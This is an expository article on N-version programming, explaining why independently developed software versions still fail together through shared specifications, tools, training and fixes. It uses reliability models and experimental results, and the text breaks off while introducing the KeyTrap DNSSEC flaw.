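# How shared specifications, tools, training and fixes make supposedly diverse versions fail together

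## What building several versions is meant to achieve

N-version programming is a way of building software that keeps giving correct results when part of it is wrong. Several teams each write a complete program from the same requirements document, without consulting one another. The programs run side by side on the same inputs, and a comparison or majority vote determines which output the system uses. Each program is called a version, which in this field never means a later release of an earlier program. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the method under this name in 1977. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) lists railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection among the uses of diverse software.

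Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to Dionysius Lardner's 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner advised having "separate and independent computers", by which he meant people, repeat the same computation, preferably by different methods.

### Why copies are not enough

Engineers had a simpler remedy for unreliable hardware, which was to install extra copies. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) describes a computer with three copies of each part and a two-out-of-three vote on their outputs. This works because physical parts mostly break at different times. If a transistor burns out in one copy, the other two keep running and outvote it.

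Unlike a defect caused by wear or heat, a mistake in a program is present from the day the programmer makes it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program that fails once on a particular input will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the mistake. Three copies of the program all contain the same mistake. Given an input that triggers it, they all produce the same wrong answer, so a vote among them does not detect the error.

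Identical copies do give some protection against failures that depend on the machine's momentary state as well as on the input. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on loosely linked machines. The pair survived 82 per cent of software-caused failures because the two machines were seldom in exactly the same state. If the input alone triggers a fault, every copy fails, however many there are.

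The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the standard example of identical units failing together. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the software tried to convert a value related to horizontal motion into a format too small to hold it, and the resulting error shut down the unit's processor. Both units were running the same code, and they stopped almost simultaneously. The launcher veered off course and broke up. The designers had planned the switch to standby for random hardware breakdown, but here the mechanism turned off what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

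### From requirements document to vote

N-version programming replaces the copies with programs written by different people. The process has five stages, and the teams still share something at each one.

Building several versions begins with a requirements document. Avizienis asks that it define completely and unambiguously what the programs must do but leave open how they do it, since every hint about method reduces how much the versions can differ. A manager may also require each team to use a different programming language, different algorithms and tools, and people with different training. But all the teams work from the same document, so an omission or ambiguity in it can lead them to make related mistakes even if they never meet. Avizienis therefore calls the document the "hard core" of the approach. It also sets the intermediate points at which the system will compare results, so the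 versions share a little of their internal structure.

The teams then work apart. Avizienis's rules forbid them to communicate with each other. A coordinating team hands out the documents, takes questions in writing, and replies either to the team that asked or to all of them at once. Avizienis uses the term "fault leak" for any path by which one mistake can reach several teams. His examples are casual conversations, common flaws in training or in manuals, and the use of the same faulty compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions). Isolation rules can stop the conversations, but they don't change what the programmers learned beforehand, and the coordinator's answers give the teams something new in common. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because isolation would also have restricted talk between software and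 system engineers, which Boeing valued as a defence against errors in the requirements.

Each version must then pass an acceptance test before it joins the system. In Avizienis's scheme, the coordinating team prepares the test data and runs the tests. If all the versions are tested on the same cases, a situation missing from those cases goes untested in every version. A wrong expected answer is worse, because it leads each team to change its program to give that same wrong answer.

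The accepted versions run in parallel on the same inputs, often from the same sensors, and may use the same type of processor and operating system. A supervising program supplies the inputs and keeps the versions synchronized. That program can also have design mistakes, and Avizienis treats protecting against them as a separate problem.

The last step is to compare the versions' outputs. With two versions, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which version is at fault, so the system is usually put into a safe state. In many protection systems, either version can order a shutdown by itself, so no vote is needed. With three or more versions, the system follows the majority. In each arrangement, the system can observe only whether the versions agree, so if two of three versions give the same wrong answer, they outvote the one that is right.

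In an 1837 passage that Avizienis quotes, Babbage planned to arrange a complicated formula in two distinct ways, punch a set of cards for each, and run both with the same constants. If the results agreed, one could be "quite secure of the accuracy of them all". Babbage missed that a wrong constant would go into both calculations, which could then agree on a wrong result.

### Faults, failures and two senses of diversity

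Judging such a system requires some distinctions that everyday talk about "bugs" blurs.

A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is a wrong or missing output on a particular input. Suppose a protection program should shut a plant down when the pressure reaches 150 bar, but the code checks for pressures above 150 instead of 150 or above. The fault is present as soon as the code is written, but the program fails only when it receives a reading of exactly 150, which may take years.

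A common fault is the same or an equivalent mistake in two or more versions. For example, two teams may both write the same faulty test from the phrase "above 150 bar" in the requirements document. A coincident failure is two or more versions failing on the same input, which can happen without a common fault. Bishop describes a NASA experiment with twenty versions of a program for an aircraft-type inertial measurement system, in which two dissimilar faults affected the module that identifies broken sensors. The faults caused wrong diagnoses for different reasons, but both tended to show themselves when a sensor's status changed, so the versions failed in the same bursts. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson insist that what matters is whether failures coincide, because the vote compares outputs. They were answering colleagues who had counted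 identical faults and found few.

Versions can also share a fault yet seldom fail together. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, imagine two teams that both misread the condition for ending a loop. One team happens to add an extra condition that ends the loop correctly on most inputs, so the two versions seldom fail together. A count of common faults is therefore fairly weak evidence of how often versions fail together, whether the count is high or low.

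The other pair of terms is nominal and achieved diversity. Nominal diversity is the set of visible differences between versions, such as teams in different countries or programs written in Ada and C. Achieved diversity is the reduction in joint failure that those differences bring. If the Ada program and the C program both contain the faulty pressure test, they have considerable nominal diversity but no achieved diversity at 150 bar. Littlewood and Strigini complain that discussions of the subject constantly confuse what managers decide with what the decisions produce. Managers control nominal diversity, but they can hardly predict achieved diversity and can measure it only to some extent afterwards. Using different programming languages, for example, can add nominal diversity without adding much achieved diversity. Bishop's review of the experiments found that some languages led to fewer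 faults than others, but that the choice of language had little to do with how often teams made common mistakes about specification or design.

### The arithmetic that made the idea attractive

The usual measure for a protection system is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it responds wrongly to a randomly chosen input from its real use. Let three versions each have a pfd of *p*, and suppose for the moment that they fail independently. The majority is wrong when exactly two versions fail or when all three do:

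3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each version fails once in 1,000 inputs, *p* is 0.001. The first term is then 0.000002997 and the second is 0.000000001, so the three-version system fails about 3 times in a million, making it more than 300 times as reliable as any one version. In a pair where either version can shut the plant down, the system fails only if both miss the demand, which happens with probability *p*², or once in a million.

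Strictly, the formula gives the chance that most of the versions fail. If the output is yes or no, two failed versions agree, and the majority is wrong. If the output is a number, they may give different wrong numbers, leaving no majority. Knight and Leveson count that as a system failure too, because the purpose of voting is to keep the service going.

Building several versions is attractive because it takes so much testing to show that a single program is highly reliable. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, a tester must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a program's probability of failure on demand is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The number grows in proportion as the target gets stricter, so showing 3 in a million directly would take roughly one and a half million demands. If three versions failed independently, testing each on 4,600 demands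 would seem to be enough to show the same reliability. Civil aviation sets a still stricter target for flight controls, usually interpreted as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and no test programme comes near demonstrating that.

All of this gain comes from multiplying the probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one tenth of each version's failures come from a single fault that all three contain. Each version still fails once in 1,000 inputs, so testing the versions separately shows the same failure rates as before. But the system now fails at least 100 times in a million, over thirty times the calculated rate, and adding a fourth or fifth version with the same fault does not prevent these shared failures.

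### Independent teams and independent failures

Writers on diverse software use "independent" in two senses. The first is that the teams did not communicate while they worked, which a project can document with its isolation rules and stored correspondence. The second, which only a record of failures can test, is that the chance of two programs failing on the same randomly chosen input equals the product of their separate chances. Learning that one version has failed on some input then gives no reason to expect that another will fail on it.

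Developing versions independently does not guarantee that they will fail independently. Two students who sit an exam in separate rooms work independently, but both may still get the hardest question wrong. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) formalised this argument for programs in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*. Some inputs are harder than others for whoever writes the program, and failures are concentrated on those inputs. Littlewood and colleagues observe that early practitioners mostly assumed that separate development, if a project could achieve it, would produce independent failures. They conclude that an assessor cannot infer that a pair of versions has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in a million because each version has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and must measure the pair itself.

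Avizienis and Chen claimed less than the product rule requires. Their "fundamental conjecture" was that independent programming efforts would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults". That could be true, and the method well worth its cost, even if failures coincided far more often than the rule predicts. Knight and Leveson object that the conjecture cannot be tested because it includes no number. Statistical independence can be tested, and it did not hold in their experiment with 27 versions.

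### Four kinds of common dependency

A common dependency is anything that two or more versions rely on or derive from. Each stage of the process leaves some of these dependencies in place. They fall into four kinds, which an assessor can check one at a time.

1. The specification. This covers the requirements document, any formulas and constants in it, and the comparison points it imposes. Separate programming is no defence against a wrong requirement. The Ariane specification left out the new rocket's trajectory and called for the processor to stop on any detected exception, and a second team writing from that text would have inherited both defects.

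2. Tools and components. Two teams may write every line of their own code separately and then pass it through one compiler, link it to one mathematical library and run it on one model of processor. A fault in any of these can reach both versions without either team making a mistake.

3. People. Programmers who have never met may have learned from the same textbooks and manuals, and may share a misconception about the problem or a habit of overlooking the same awkward case.

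4. Later changes. Versions that start out different can grow alike through what reaches them afterwards: answers sent to all teams, common test sets, corrections and new features. Avizienis wanted isolation to continue after delivery for this reason. When a related fault turns up in two versions, his procedure is to write a specification for its removal and give each version to a separate maintenance team, because one engineer who repairs both can put the same new mistake into each.

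## Estimating how often diverse versions will fail together

A common dependency matters because it can change the probability that two versions fail on the same input. Since 1985, researchers have modelled how far that probability falls above or below the product of the versions' separate probabilities of failure on demand (pfds). Most of these models describe a pair in which either version can act alone, as in a reactor shutdown system.

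### Why isolated teams still fail together

In *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, Eckhardt and Lee treat each version a project commissions as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write from one requirements document, working in one particular way. Nobody can tell beforehand which mistakes the version will contain.

The difficulty function θ(*x*) is the proportion of the population that fails on input *x*, which is also the probability that a version drawn at random will fail on it. If 5% of the possible programs mishandle a pressure of exactly 150 bar, θ(150 bar) is 0.05.

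The derivation has four steps.

1. Hold one input *x* fixed. A randomly drawn version fails on it with probability θ(*x*).
2. Two completely isolated teams make separate draws, so neither result affects the other. Both versions fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)².
3. In real use the inputs vary. Take the average over all of them, weighting each by how often it occurs, and write E for that average. One version's expected pfd is E[θ], and the pair's expected probability of joint failure is E[θ²].
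4. The variance of a quantity, which measures how widely it spreads around its average, equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is what the product rule would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur in use is equally difficult. So even perfectly isolated teams, if they work in the same way, will on average produce versions that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The two failures are independent on any single input (step 2), but not once the input is itself uncertain (step 3).

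Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs have a θ of 0.001 and the other 10 per cent have a θ of 0.05. The expected pfd of one version is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. If two versions failed independently, the probability of joint failure would be the square of this, 0.0000348. The true probability is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.000251, which is about seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent of inputs with the higher θ.

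Although the teams have exchanged no information, one version's failure is evidence that the other will fail too, because the input is then more likely to be hard. In this example, if the first version has just failed, there is an 85 per cent chance that the input was hard. The second version's chance of failing on the same input is then 4.25 per cent instead of 0.59 per cent.

A majority vote among three versions also fails more often than independence would predict. Its chance of failure on an input is 3θ² − 2θ³, which averages 0.00073 over the example's inputs, against 0.00010 under independence. Adding versions helps only on inputs that most programmers would get right. On an input that 60 per cent of programmers get wrong, a single version has a 60 per cent chance of failing, a majority vote of three has a 65 per cent chance and a majority vote of five has a 68 per cent chance.

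Researchers can seldom plot a real difficulty function, because it takes a large number of programs written for the same task. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, got them from a programming contest website. One contest problem gives two whole numbers and asks for the longest of certain number sequences starting anywhere between them. In the groups he examined, a third of the first attempts did not properly handle cases where the first number was larger. That oversight dominates the difficulty function, which is high over the roughly half of test inputs where the first number is larger.

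The Eckhardt and Lee result describes an average over all the pairs of versions that a process could produce. A particular pair may have no failing input in common, or may fail together every time (Salako and Strigini, 2013, *When Does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*).

### Two processes that find different inputs hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that both teams work in the same way. Each process now has its own difficulty function, θ₁ or θ₂, and the same steps lead to

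E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the two functions tend to be high on the same inputs. It is negative if one tends to be high where the other is low, in which case the pair fails together less often than independent versions would.

If the numbers are the same as before but a different 10 per cent of inputs is hard for each process, both difficulties are 0.001 on 80 per cent of inputs. On the other 20 per cent, one is 0.05 and the other 0.001. The probability of joint failure is then 0.8 × 0.001² + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000108, less than a third of the figure for independent failures. In the extreme case, where for every input at least one process never produces a version that fails on it, the two versions never fail together, even though both may contain faults.

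The advantage depends heavily on how little the hard inputs overlap. In this example, it disappears once the two processes share a tenth of their hard inputs. If they share half, the probability of joint failure is 0.000131, nearly four times the figure for independent failures. A manager who orders the second team to use another method seldom knows how much the hard inputs will overlap. Salako and Strigini note that two development processes always differ somehow, and that this alone is no reason to expect an especially low probability of joint failure.

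Van der Meulen found that contest programmers writing in Pascal made almost none of the mistakes in counting loops that were common in C and C++, so the language did affect which faults people made. But pairing a C program with a Pascal program improved reliability by only 13 per cent more than pairing programs from pools split at random, and pairing a C++ program with a Pascal program improved it by only 7 per cent more.

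### Teams that share influences

Both models assume that teams work in complete isolation, but real teams receive the same clarifications and test cases and often work to the same deadline. Salako and Strigini extend the models by adding common influences, meaning any uncertain event or circumstance that affects both developments.

Suppose a coordinator sends both teams the same answer about the 150 bar limit. Nine times in ten the answer is clear, and each team has a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular input wrong. One time in ten it is misleading, and the chance rises to 50 per cent. Averaged over both cases, each version fails on that input with probability 0.059. If two coordinators had written separate answers, with the same odds of being misleading, both versions would fail with probability 0.059², or 0.0035. With one shared answer, the probability is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5²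 = 0.0251, again about seven times as high.

The difference, 0.0216, is a covariance on that one input, produced by uncertainty about the answer. Write C(*x*) for this covariance on input *x*. Averaged over all inputs, the full formula is

joint failure = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂) + E[C(*x*)]

The middle term comes from differences between inputs, and the last from differences between the ways the project might have gone. Something that the teams are certain to share, such as a textbook that everybody in the trade has read, makes some inputs harder for both teams, so it enters through the difficulty functions θ₁ and θ₂ rather than the last term. Likewise, once an assessor knows the coordinator's answer, its effect is included in θ₁ and θ₂ and no longer contributes to the last term.

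Salako and Strigini prove three theorems about the expected pfd of a pair in which either version can act alone.

Suppose the two development processes are statistically identical and share a finite number of mutually independent influences. If a manager replaces one shared influence with two separate ones, drawn independently from the same distribution, the expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) falls or stays the same. For example, the manager could generate two test sets by the same method, one for each version, instead of using one set for both. This result requires everything else to stay unchanged, so it does not cover dropping a round of shared testing, which would probably make the versions themselves worse.

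*Separating different processes.* If the processes differ, the same replacement is safe as long as the influence never pushes the two difficulties in opposite directions, whatever the input and the other influences. A shifting delivery date plausibly meets this condition, since less time makes every input riskier for both teams. If the influence always pushes them in opposite directions, keeping it shared is better. For example, a rule that the teams must choose different algorithms links their work but may reduce joint failures.

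If a pair of versions built by process A has the same expected pfd as a pair built by process B, then a pair with one version from each process has an expected pfd no higher than that. Littlewood and Miller proved this for isolated teams, and Salako and Strigini show that it also holds with shared influences. It follows because the average of (θ₁ − θ₂)² cannot be negative, so the average of θ₁θ₂ cannot exceed the midpoint between the averages of θ₁² and θ₂².

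The theorems rank ways of working but don't show how much better the preferred one is. Isolation is also not always best. Testing both versions on the same extra cases may make their remaining failures more alike and still improve the system, because each version fails less often. For a system already delivered, Salako and Strigini write that the results can support a claim that the development approach was appropriate, "but nothing more".

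### The dependency factor

With versions that actually exist, an assessor can count failures. The dependency factor *D* compares the observed rate of joint failure with the rate that independence would give:

*D* = P(both fail) ÷ (P(first fails) × P(second fails))

A factor of 1 means the versions fail independently. The factor is 7.2 in the worked example with identical processes and 0.31 in the one with opposite strengths. If two versions have the same pfd *p* and always fail together, the factor is 1/*p*, so the worst possible value grows as the versions improve. It is 100 for a pfd of 0.01 and 10,000 for a pfd of 0.0001.

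Bishop's 1995 review reports measurements from PODS, a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a reactor protection program. In a follow-up, the experimenters switched individual faults on in early versions and measured the factor for every pair of faults. The values ranged from far below 1 to far above it. The lowest came from pairs in which one fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other always a wrong 0, so whenever one function was wrong, the other was right.

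Most of the high values came from known faults in the requirements, but some came from pairs of unrelated faults that coincided because of the logic of the task. For example, a program might have to raise an alarm if any of several conditions holds. If it wrongly finds one condition true, the mistake is visible only when all the others are false, since otherwise the alarm would have sounded anyway. Suppose the correct output is "no alarm" on 1 input in 50, and on those inputs two versions err independently with probabilities *a* and *b*. Their overall failure probabilities are *a*/50 and *b*/50, but they fail together with probability *ab*/50, so the dependency factor is 50 however small *a* and *b* are. Bishop calls this effect error masking.

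### Counting common faults

Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, starts from faults instead of inputs. He assumes a fixed set of possible mistakes for a given task, and each team independently makes mistake *i* with probability *s*(*i*). The average number of faults in a version is the sum of the *s*(*i*), and the average number common to two versions is the sum of their squares. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the common-fault proportion β, the share of one version's faults that the other also contains. If every possible mistake has a 1 per cent chance of being made, β is 0.01. A few more likely mistakes raise β quickly because the probabilities are squared.

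To get from faults to failures, Bishop adds two assumptions: common faults and unshared faults cause failures equally often on average, and the unshared faults in the two versions fail independently. If each version has the same pfd, the pair fails through a common fault with probability β × pfd and through a chance coincidence of unshared faults with probability ((1 − β) × pfd)². Dividing one version's pfd by the sum of these gives the improvement ratio

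*R* = 1 / (β + (1 − β)² × pfd)

For β = 0.01 and a pfd of 0.001, the denominator is 0.01 + 0.9801 × 0.001 = 0.01098, so *R* is about 91. If the versions failed independently, the pair would be 1,000 times less likely to fail than one version.

| pfd of each version | *R* if β = 0.1 | *R* if β = 0.01 | *R* if β = 0.001 | *R* if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
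| 0.01 | 9.3 | 51 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 501 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 99 | 909 | 10,000 |

Unreliable versions fail almost independently because coincident failures from unshared faults far outnumber failures from common faults. As the versions improve, these coincidences become rare much faster than failures from common faults do, and *R* levels off at 1/β. Reducing each version's failure probability tenfold then reduces the pair's only tenfold, rather than the hundredfold the product rule predicts.

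By the same formula, if β stays fixed, the dependency factor rises as the versions become more reliable. With β at 0.01, the factor is about 2 for versions with a pfd of 0.01, about 11 at 0.001 and about 101 at 0.0001. An assessor who measures the factor on early, faulty versions and applies it to the finished ones will therefore underestimate how often they fail together.

### The plateau in contest programs

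The best evidence for this levelling off comes from van der Meulen's work with Miguel Revilla, who maintained the contest website and supplied its archive. They analysed 89,402 programs written to 61 specifications, keeping only each author's first attempt. Most specifications had a test of 2,500 or 10,000 inputs. They used the results to calculate how often an average program failed and how often an average pair failed together. They then removed the least reliable programs, a few at a time, and repeated the calculation on the rest.

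Pairs from unreliable pools failed together about as often as independence predicts. In more reliable pools, the improvement over a single program levelled off at a factor of around 100 on average, which matches a β of 0.01. The formula roughly fits the averages for separate bands. For pools with a pfd between 0.001 and 0.01, the average pair was 68 times better than a single program, and the formula predicts 51 to 91. For pools with a pfd between 0.0001 and 0.001, the average pair was 135 times better, and the formula predicts 91 to 99.

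Bishop took the β value of 0.01 from the plateau, so the agreement in height proves little. The agreement in shape is better evidence. He also had earlier contest data in which most groups of programs that failed identically made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the total, which suggests a β of 0.01 or less independently of the plateau.

The results behind these averages vary very widely between specifications, most of all among the most reliable programs. On one problem, which asks for the last non-zero digit of a factorial, the best of the incorrect programs all failed on the same input, 9375, so adding a second version from that group brought no benefit. The contest's automatic judge accepted two different answers for that input. Bishop's review found a similar spread in the NASA experiment with twenty versions. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the possible groups of three masked every failure,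 depending on the operating mode, but the average group still failed a quarter as often as a single version, and one group in ten reduced failures by 20 per cent or less.

A factor of 100 is also a poor default for industrial software. The contest programs were tiny, nobody controlled how the programmers worked, and van der Meulen and Revilla compare the programs to single modules before any verification. Discarding bad programs from a pool raises reliability in a different way from finding and repairing faults in two particular programs.

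### Why testing cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli (1991) argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the level of reliability required of flight controls, testing cannot show that a particular set of versions is an exception.

If the allowed probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, ten copies of the whole system, tested continuously, would take over 100,000 years on average to produce the first failure.

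Multiplying the failure rates of separately tested versions gives a sound estimate of how often they will fail together only if they fail independently. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, run once a second, and are subject to a majority vote, independence implies that the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing during an hour. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli calculate, the same individual rates are compatible with any probability from 0 to about 1 in 100.

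Narrowing that range requires measuring how often versions fail together. The voted system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so the probability of each joint failure must be below the target failure probability for the whole system. Showing that takes as much testing as showing the system's reliability directly, which the developer was trying to avoid.

A long test without joint failures is also weak evidence that versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and any two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have a more than 90 per cent chance of showing no joint failures. The developer might reasonably conclude that the versions were independent and claim a joint failure rate of 3 in 10 billion hours, which is over 300 times too low.

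Butler and Finelli also consider replacing the independence assumption with a more realistic model that predicts joint failures from easily measured quantities. Checking such a model would require testing many sets of versions at the same extreme reliability, which raises the same difficulty. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's could reject independence because their programs failed often enough to be seen failing together, but no feasible experiment can confirm independence for versions that almost never fail. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers will probably use diverse software anyway in systems that need this reliability. They think the choice between diversity and mathematical proof of correctness then has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

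### What an assessor can still estimate

Many protection systems have much less demanding targets. Littlewood and colleagues report that the primary protection software of the Sizewell B reactor had a required pfd of 1 in 10,000, and that the British nuclear inspectorate later accepted 1 in 1,000. At those levels an assessor can test the pair directly, without assuming that the versions fail independently. To support 1 in 1,000, the pair must complete 4,600 demands without a joint failure, the same number as for a single program. To support 1 in 10,000, it must complete about 46,000. These numbers hold however strongly the versions depend on each other, provided that the test can detect a wrong answer that both versions give.

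Evidence about single versions also limits how often a pair can fail, because a pair in which either version can act alone cannot fail more often than its better version. If one version has a demonstrated probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000, the pair's probability is no higher, and any claim that it is lower relies on the diversity between the versions.

Records of the faults found during development can support some of that credit, because β can be estimated from the proportion of faults in one version that have a counterpart in the other. Such records are usually too small to support a claim of large improvement. If a project finds 20 faults in one version and none of them in the other, β could still be as high as 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence, treating the faults as a random sample. The improvement ratio would then level off at about 7. The project would need 299 faults with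 no match to bring the limit on β down to 0.01 and support a ratio near 100. The records also leave out the faults that matter for the delivered system, which are the ones nobody has found. If testing removes unshared faults more readily than shared ones, the shared proportion among the remaining faults will be higher than in the records.

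## Checking the shared specification

The requirements document is the first common dependency to check, because every version derives from it and testing is poor at removing its mistakes. At the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre (KFK), three teams worked from one specification, using three programming languages, to write a reactor-trip program, which decides when to shut down a reactor. Bishop reports that 12 of the 104 faults found in the whole project came from the specification, but so did 10 of the 18 still present after acceptance testing. In ten cases, two of the three versions contained the same fault. An estimate of the common-fault proportion (β) based on all 104 faults would probably have been too low for the finished programs.

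### Four kinds of specification fault

In the earlier example, a protection program must shut a plant down at 150 bar. Its requirements document can cause harm in four ways, and comparing versions exposes some of them better than others.

The requirement may be wrong. If the vessel is safe only up to 140 bar, every team that correctly follows the specification will write a program that acts too late. At 145 bar, none of the versions triggers a shutdown. Comparing the versions cannot reveal this mistake, because their outputs differ only if a team departs from the specification.

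The specification may omit a case, such as a pressure sensor that stops sending readings. One team may program its version to shut the plant down, while another has its version keep using the last reading. The two versions then disagree in a test that includes a lost signal, and the investigation leads back to the gap in the specification. If both teams choose to keep the last reading, the versions agree and the test does not reveal the gap.

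The specification's wording may be ambiguous. If teams read "above 150 bar" differently, their versions will disagree at exactly 150 bar, so an ambiguity that splits the teams is fairly easy to find. An ambiguity that most teams misread in the same way is more dangerous. If two of three teams misread the phrase, a test will still show a disagreement, but in operation the two wrong versions will outvote the correct one.

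Finally, the specification may prescribe the method. It might require every version to average the last five pressure readings and submit that average for comparison before continuing. If averaging hides a short surge, all the versions miss it, although a team free to choose its own method might have caught it. Even a sound method, when prescribed, makes the programs more alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct.

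### What the experiments found

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) shows that comparing versions exposes a gap in the specification more easily when teams resolve it differently. The programmers were experienced and the quality control was good, but running the finished programs against each other revealed seven faults, all caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five were in only one version each, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, so comparison could expose them easily. The other two were each in two versions. These counts give a β of about 0.22, which would limit the improvement from a second version to a factor of between four and five, though seven faults are too few for a reliable estimate.

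NASA's 1985 experiment was larger, with twenty versions. Two-person teams at four American universities each wrote a version of the inertial measurement program, which estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. The specification caused trouble from the start. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*, the report on this stage, reprints over 200 of the developers' questions about it. Bishop puts the average at 150 questions per team, so the report must omit most of them or merge repeated ones.

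Published fault counts for this experiment differ widely because they refer to different stages of testing. *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) describes three stages, the first of which was a short acceptance test of 75 cases. Of the 20 versions that passed it, 15 still failed to compute certain outputs for a sensor that had already failed. Vouk and McAllister trace this fault to an unclear passage in the specification and to the programmers' limited knowledge of the application. On some inputs, eight versions gave the same wrong value for the system's status. The status can only be true or false, so any two wrong answers match. But as many as six versions also agreed on a wrong acceleration, which is a set of three real numbers. These groups of matching errors arose from several faults acting together, not from a single fault.

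Before the second stage, the organisers added their clarifications to the specification and gave the programs to new programmers. This certification stage used about 1,200 test cases and eliminated all the specification faults. The third stage ran more than 900,000 cases that simulated operation, and by then no remaining fault was in more than five versions. Another account, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, covers system testing and counts 61 distinct faults. Seven of them tended to make versions fail together, and the most widespread was in 14 versions. Most of the seven were trivial, and the only two that were hard to detect came from ambiguities in the specification.

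Other published figures for the NASA versions are higher than Bishop's fourfold gain for the average group of three. A table in Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives failure rates of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a 30-fold gain. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, put the gain at 80 to 330 times, assuming that a single version failed on 6.9 per cent of inputs. But they also report almost 100,000 failures from 14 versions on 920,746 inputs, which is less than 0.8 per cent per version. At that rate, the gain is between 9 and 37 times, much nearer to the other two figures.

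None of these ratios measures the harm done by the specification alone, because certification had removed the specification faults before the simulated operation began. Some of the remaining failures came from cases the programmers had wrongly assumed could not occur. *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) reports that five versions mishandled one such case, a pattern of sensor disagreement.

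### Reusing a corrected specification

Later experiments started from better specifications. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams wrote an automatic landing program for an airliner in six languages: Pascal, C, Ada, Modula-2, Prolog and T. Bishop counts 93 faults, only two of them common faults related to the specification. One arose from illegible text and the other from a team's failure to act on a change to the document. Shared faults again made up a larger proportion of those found late. The UCLA researchers found one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance and another among the five found by later testing.

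The University of Iowa and Rockwell repeated the landing task with a revised specification. *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm* (Lyu and He, 1993) reports that 40 students worked in 15 teams. The teams asked an average of 11 questions each, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment, and Bishop records no specification faults after acceptance testing. Of the 12 versions analysed, seven had no known faults after a first acceptance test. At that stage, the average group of three failed about 13 times less often than a single version, or about 58 times less often with the voting system's error correction included. After a second acceptance test, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults, so every possible group of three masked all the failures.

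Cai and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they gave NASA's sensor task, with the corrected specification, to 34 student teams in Hong Kong in 2002. Very few specification faults came to light during development. In 100,000 simulated operational inputs, 30 versions never failed, and no input made three or more versions fail together. There were 57 joint failures of two versions, compared with about 63 expected if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates.

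Cai and colleagues overestimate what a third version adds. They claim that three versions with a majority vote are 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one, partly because they count each joint failure against only one group of three. Any two versions that fail together belong to 32 of the possible groups, and the vote fails in all 32. When all of these failures are counted, the average group failed about 450 times less often than the average version, which is still a large improvement.

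The Hong Kong teams had a corrected specification, but they also had four members instead of two, wrote in C instead of Pascal and had to pass about 1,200 acceptance cases instead of 75. They still repeated some of the NASA teams' programming mistakes. The experiment supports using a specification that earlier projects have already corrected, but it cannot show how much of the gain came from doing so.

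Correction of this kind mainly removes omissions and ambiguities, which programmers notice and ask about, but a wrong requirement can go unnoticed through any number of projects. NASA's certification tests counted an answer as correct if it matched the output of a reference program, and a reference program built to the same requirements repeats any errors in them. The operational tests were a better check on the requirements because they drew on a simulation of the aircraft's motion. To find a wrong requirement, an assessor needs evidence from outside the specification, such as a physical simulation, operating records or a review by people who know the hazard.

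### A flawed standard and a missing setting

Separately written programs on the internet often follow the same specification, a public standard. In February 2024, researchers at the German cybersecurity centre ATHENE disclosed a flaw called KeyTrap in DNSSEC, the standard for adding digital signatures to the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Elias Heftrig, Haya Schulmann and colleagues described it in *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*.

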